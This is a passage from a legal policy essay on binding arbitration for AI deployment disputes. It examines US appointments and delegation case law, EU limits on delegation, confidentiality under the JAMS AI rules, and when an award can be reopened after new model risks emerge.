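However, the arbitrators in *Thomas* decided only how much one company owed another. The EPA decided whether the pesticide was safe enough to sell, and the law forbade it to delay registration while the companies argued about the price. The case therefore supports compulsory arbitration over, for example, how developers should share the cost of a safety test they all rely on. It gives much weaker support to arbitration over when a model may go on sale. The Court also did not decide whether the law gave arbitrators a clear standard for setting the price, or whether so little review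 was unfair to the parties.

### Trains: arbitration over the rules themselves

An arbitration scheme that Congress created to break a deadlock over railroad regulation did not survive a court challenge. Amtrak, the national passenger railroad, runs most of its trains on tracks that freight railroads own. In 2008, Congress told Amtrak and the Federal Railroad Administration to write standards together for matters such as delays. If they did not finish within 180 days, a party could ask another agency, the Surface Transportation Board, to appoint an arbitrator whose decision would bind them. The freight railroads objected that stricter standards would force them to change their own schedules and expose them to investigations and penalties.

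The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, first ruled that Congress had unconstitutionally given public power to Amtrak, a private company. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that Amtrak counts as part of the government for this purpose. In *Association of American Railroads v. United States Department of Transportation* (2016), the D.C. Circuit then found two other constitutional violations.

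One objection was that it is unfair to let Amtrak regulate freight railroads, because it has a duty to seek profit and competes with them for space on the tracks. The government replied that the Railroad Administration had to agree to every standard. The judges answered that requiring the Administration's agreement was a weak safeguard, because an arbitrator could side with Amtrak and overrule the Administration.

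The other violation concerned the arbitrator's appointment. The Constitution requires the President to appoint the most senior federal officers with the Senate's approval. The judges treated the arbitrator as one of those officers because the arbitrator could issue binding federal standards that nobody could review. An agency therefore could not appoint one, even for a single dispute.

Nobody had used the arbitration clause, because Amtrak and the Administration had reached an agreement. The D.C. Circuit said this did not matter, since the threat of arbitration had already pushed the two sides toward compromise.

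In *Association of American Railroads v. United States Department of Transportation* (2018), the D.C. Circuit repaired the law by removing the arbitration clause and leaving the rest in place. Amtrak could still help write the standards because a neutral agency could now refuse to approve them. One judge dissented, reading the earlier decision as barring Amtrak from the process altogether. The Supreme Court declined to take the case in 2019 (*Association of American Railroads v. Department of Transportation*).

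The fairness ruling would matter for AI if developers gained power over their competitors. For example, smaller developers could make the freight railroads' argument if a statute bound them to the jailbreak scale that Anthropic and its partners are drafting, and an arbitrator could impose it over an agency's objection.

### Leaving an official with the last word

Later Supreme Court decisions support the ruling on appointments. In *United States v. Arthrex* (2021), the Court held that patent judges had too much power for the way they were appointed, because no senior official could review their decisions. It solved the problem by letting the head of the patent office review them. *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management* (2025) concerned a panel of volunteer medical experts whose recommendations determine which preventive services insurers must cover for free. The Court upheld the arrangement because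 the Health Secretary can dismiss the experts and review their recommendations before they take effect.

The same approach works for private bodies. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a telephone subsidy program in which a private company does much of the calculation, because a federal agency makes the final decisions. *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024) requires a jury trial when the securities regulator seeks fines for fraud, so an AI panel should avoid imposing fines.

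Under these cases, a panel is constitutionally safer if an official can overrule it, but then its decision is no longer final. If the Commerce Secretary issued the disputed order, letting the Secretary overrule the panel would bring back the conflict of interest that arbitration was supposed to remove. Congress could instead require the President to nominate and the Senate to confirm every panel member. That would give the panel more authority, but it would be slow and would make the appointments political.

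A better arrangement would let an award take effect unless a Senate-confirmed official from another department reversed it within a few days and published the reasons. The official would seldom have the time or expertise to redo the panel's work, and would have to take public responsibility for any reversal. The panel's award would therefore settle most cases, though it would not be strictly binding.

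Arbitration that an agency enters voluntarily may not need such a safeguard. In 1995, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that a private arbitrator hired for one case does not hold a federal office. The railroad decision casts some doubt on this, because that arbitrator would also have served for only one dispute. But the freight railroads had not agreed to arbitrate, whereas everyone bound by a voluntary award has.

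The federal rule on appointments does not apply to state governments. Michigan's Supreme Court upheld the state's compulsory arbitration for police and firefighters in 1980, partly because the law listed the factors arbitrators had to consider. A state would face fewer constitutional obstacles than Congress in creating a binding panel for AI disputes, but the panel's awards could not override federal export controls.

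### The limits in the European Union

European law also restricts how far public bodies can hand over their power. In *Meroni* (1958), the EU's Court of Justice held that an EU institution may delegate clearly defined tasks to an outside body but not a broad discretion to make policy. The Court was more flexible in 2014, when it let the EU's securities regulator ban certain trades in an emergency. But the regulator was a public agency, and the law set detailed conditions for its decisions, which courts could review.

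Under these rulings, a panel could probably test whether a general-purpose model met a fixed standard, but it probably could not decide how much risk Europeans should bear. The AI Act also gives the European Commission exclusive power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, so unless legislators change that, a panel can advise the Commission but not bind it.

Developers and auditors in Europe can still arbitrate under a private contract, but national courts must be able to refuse an award that violates fundamental EU rules. In 2025, the Court of Justice required effective court review of sports arbitration, which football's governing bodies impose on clubs as a condition of taking part. A developer that had to accept arbitration to sell its model could ask for the same protection.

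### Secret awards and public reasons

Companies often choose arbitration because it is private, and JAMS's AI rules offer more secrecy than its standard rules. O'Neal and Artigliere point out in *Pioneering Dispute Resolution* that the standard rules require only JAMS and the arbitrator to keep a case confidential, while the AI rules also bind the parties and their lawyers. The default protective order also bars the parties from using information from the case for any other purpose.

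Confidentiality rules suit a dispute over a software contract. In a deployment dispute, however, an auditor might learn at the hearing that a model can help attackers break into hospitals. The rules permit disclosure that the law requires, but where no law requires it, the auditor could not warn the hospitals. A contract for these disputes should expressly allow both sides to report serious dangers to the government and to the people who need to protect themselves.

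Secret awards would also repeat a problem of the Fable 5 settlement, which left other developers guessing what the government would accept. The ordinary JAMS procedure already requires the arbitrator to give the parties concise written reasons, so publishing them would take little extra work. The parties could agree in advance to release the reasons within a week, but withhold any description of a flaw until the developer has fixed it. The arbitrator should decide what to remove, because a developer could otherwise label every embarrassing finding a security risk.

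In arbitration with a federal agency, the award must include a brief explanation unless the agency's rules provide otherwise, but the Code forbids anyone to use it as a precedent or even consider it in a factually unrelated case. A developer could not cite the award from a rival's dispute to show that 7 weeks was reasonable. This protects agencies from being tied to one arbitrator's view, but it would also prevent earlier awards from making later ones more predictable. Congress would have to write an exception to let arbitrators consider such awards in AI disputes.

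### Reopening an award when the facts change

Finality is useful in a wage dispute because the contract will expire and the parties can bargain again. But a month after an award on an AI model, a user may discover that the model has a dangerous ability, and the ordinary rules offer little help. A JAMS arbitrator can reopen the hearing only before issuing the award. Afterward, the parties can request only corrections of errors such as a wrong sum or a typing mistake, and they must do so within seven days. A court could cancel the award if the developer had concealed the ability, but not if the developer didn't know about it. The Federal Arbitration Act gives a party only three months to ask a court to cancel an award.

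The contract or the statute therefore needs to say when an award can be reopened. A confirmed serious incident, a test showing a new dangerous ability, or a major change to the model or its safeguards should be enough. The developer should also be able to ask for an award to be reopened. If the arbitrator ordered a 12-week delay because of one flaw and the developer fixes it in five weeks, the developer should be able to ask for an earlier release.

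If an award were too easy to reopen, the developer would not have a settled decision. An auditor that lost could keep returning with slightly different tests, and customers would hesitate to depend on the model. JAMS's emergency procedure sensibly lets a party ask to change an emergency order only on the basis of changed circumstances. A party seeking to reopen a deployment award should likewise have to present something it could not have presented at the hearing. The original arbitrator, who already knows the evidence, could decide within a few days whether the new material justifies another hearing and whether the model should return to restricted release in the meantime.

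The arbitrator could also give the award an expiry date. In the running example, the order might allow 500 customers to use the model for 12 weeks and require a short review in week 10, before general release. If nothing new had happened, the review would take a day or two. If customers had found a serious flaw, the arbitrator could extend the restriction without overturning the original award.

A review or appeal cannot undo the publication of a model's weights, so an award that permits publication is final in practice. The arbitrator should grant that permission only after the review and any appeal have ended.
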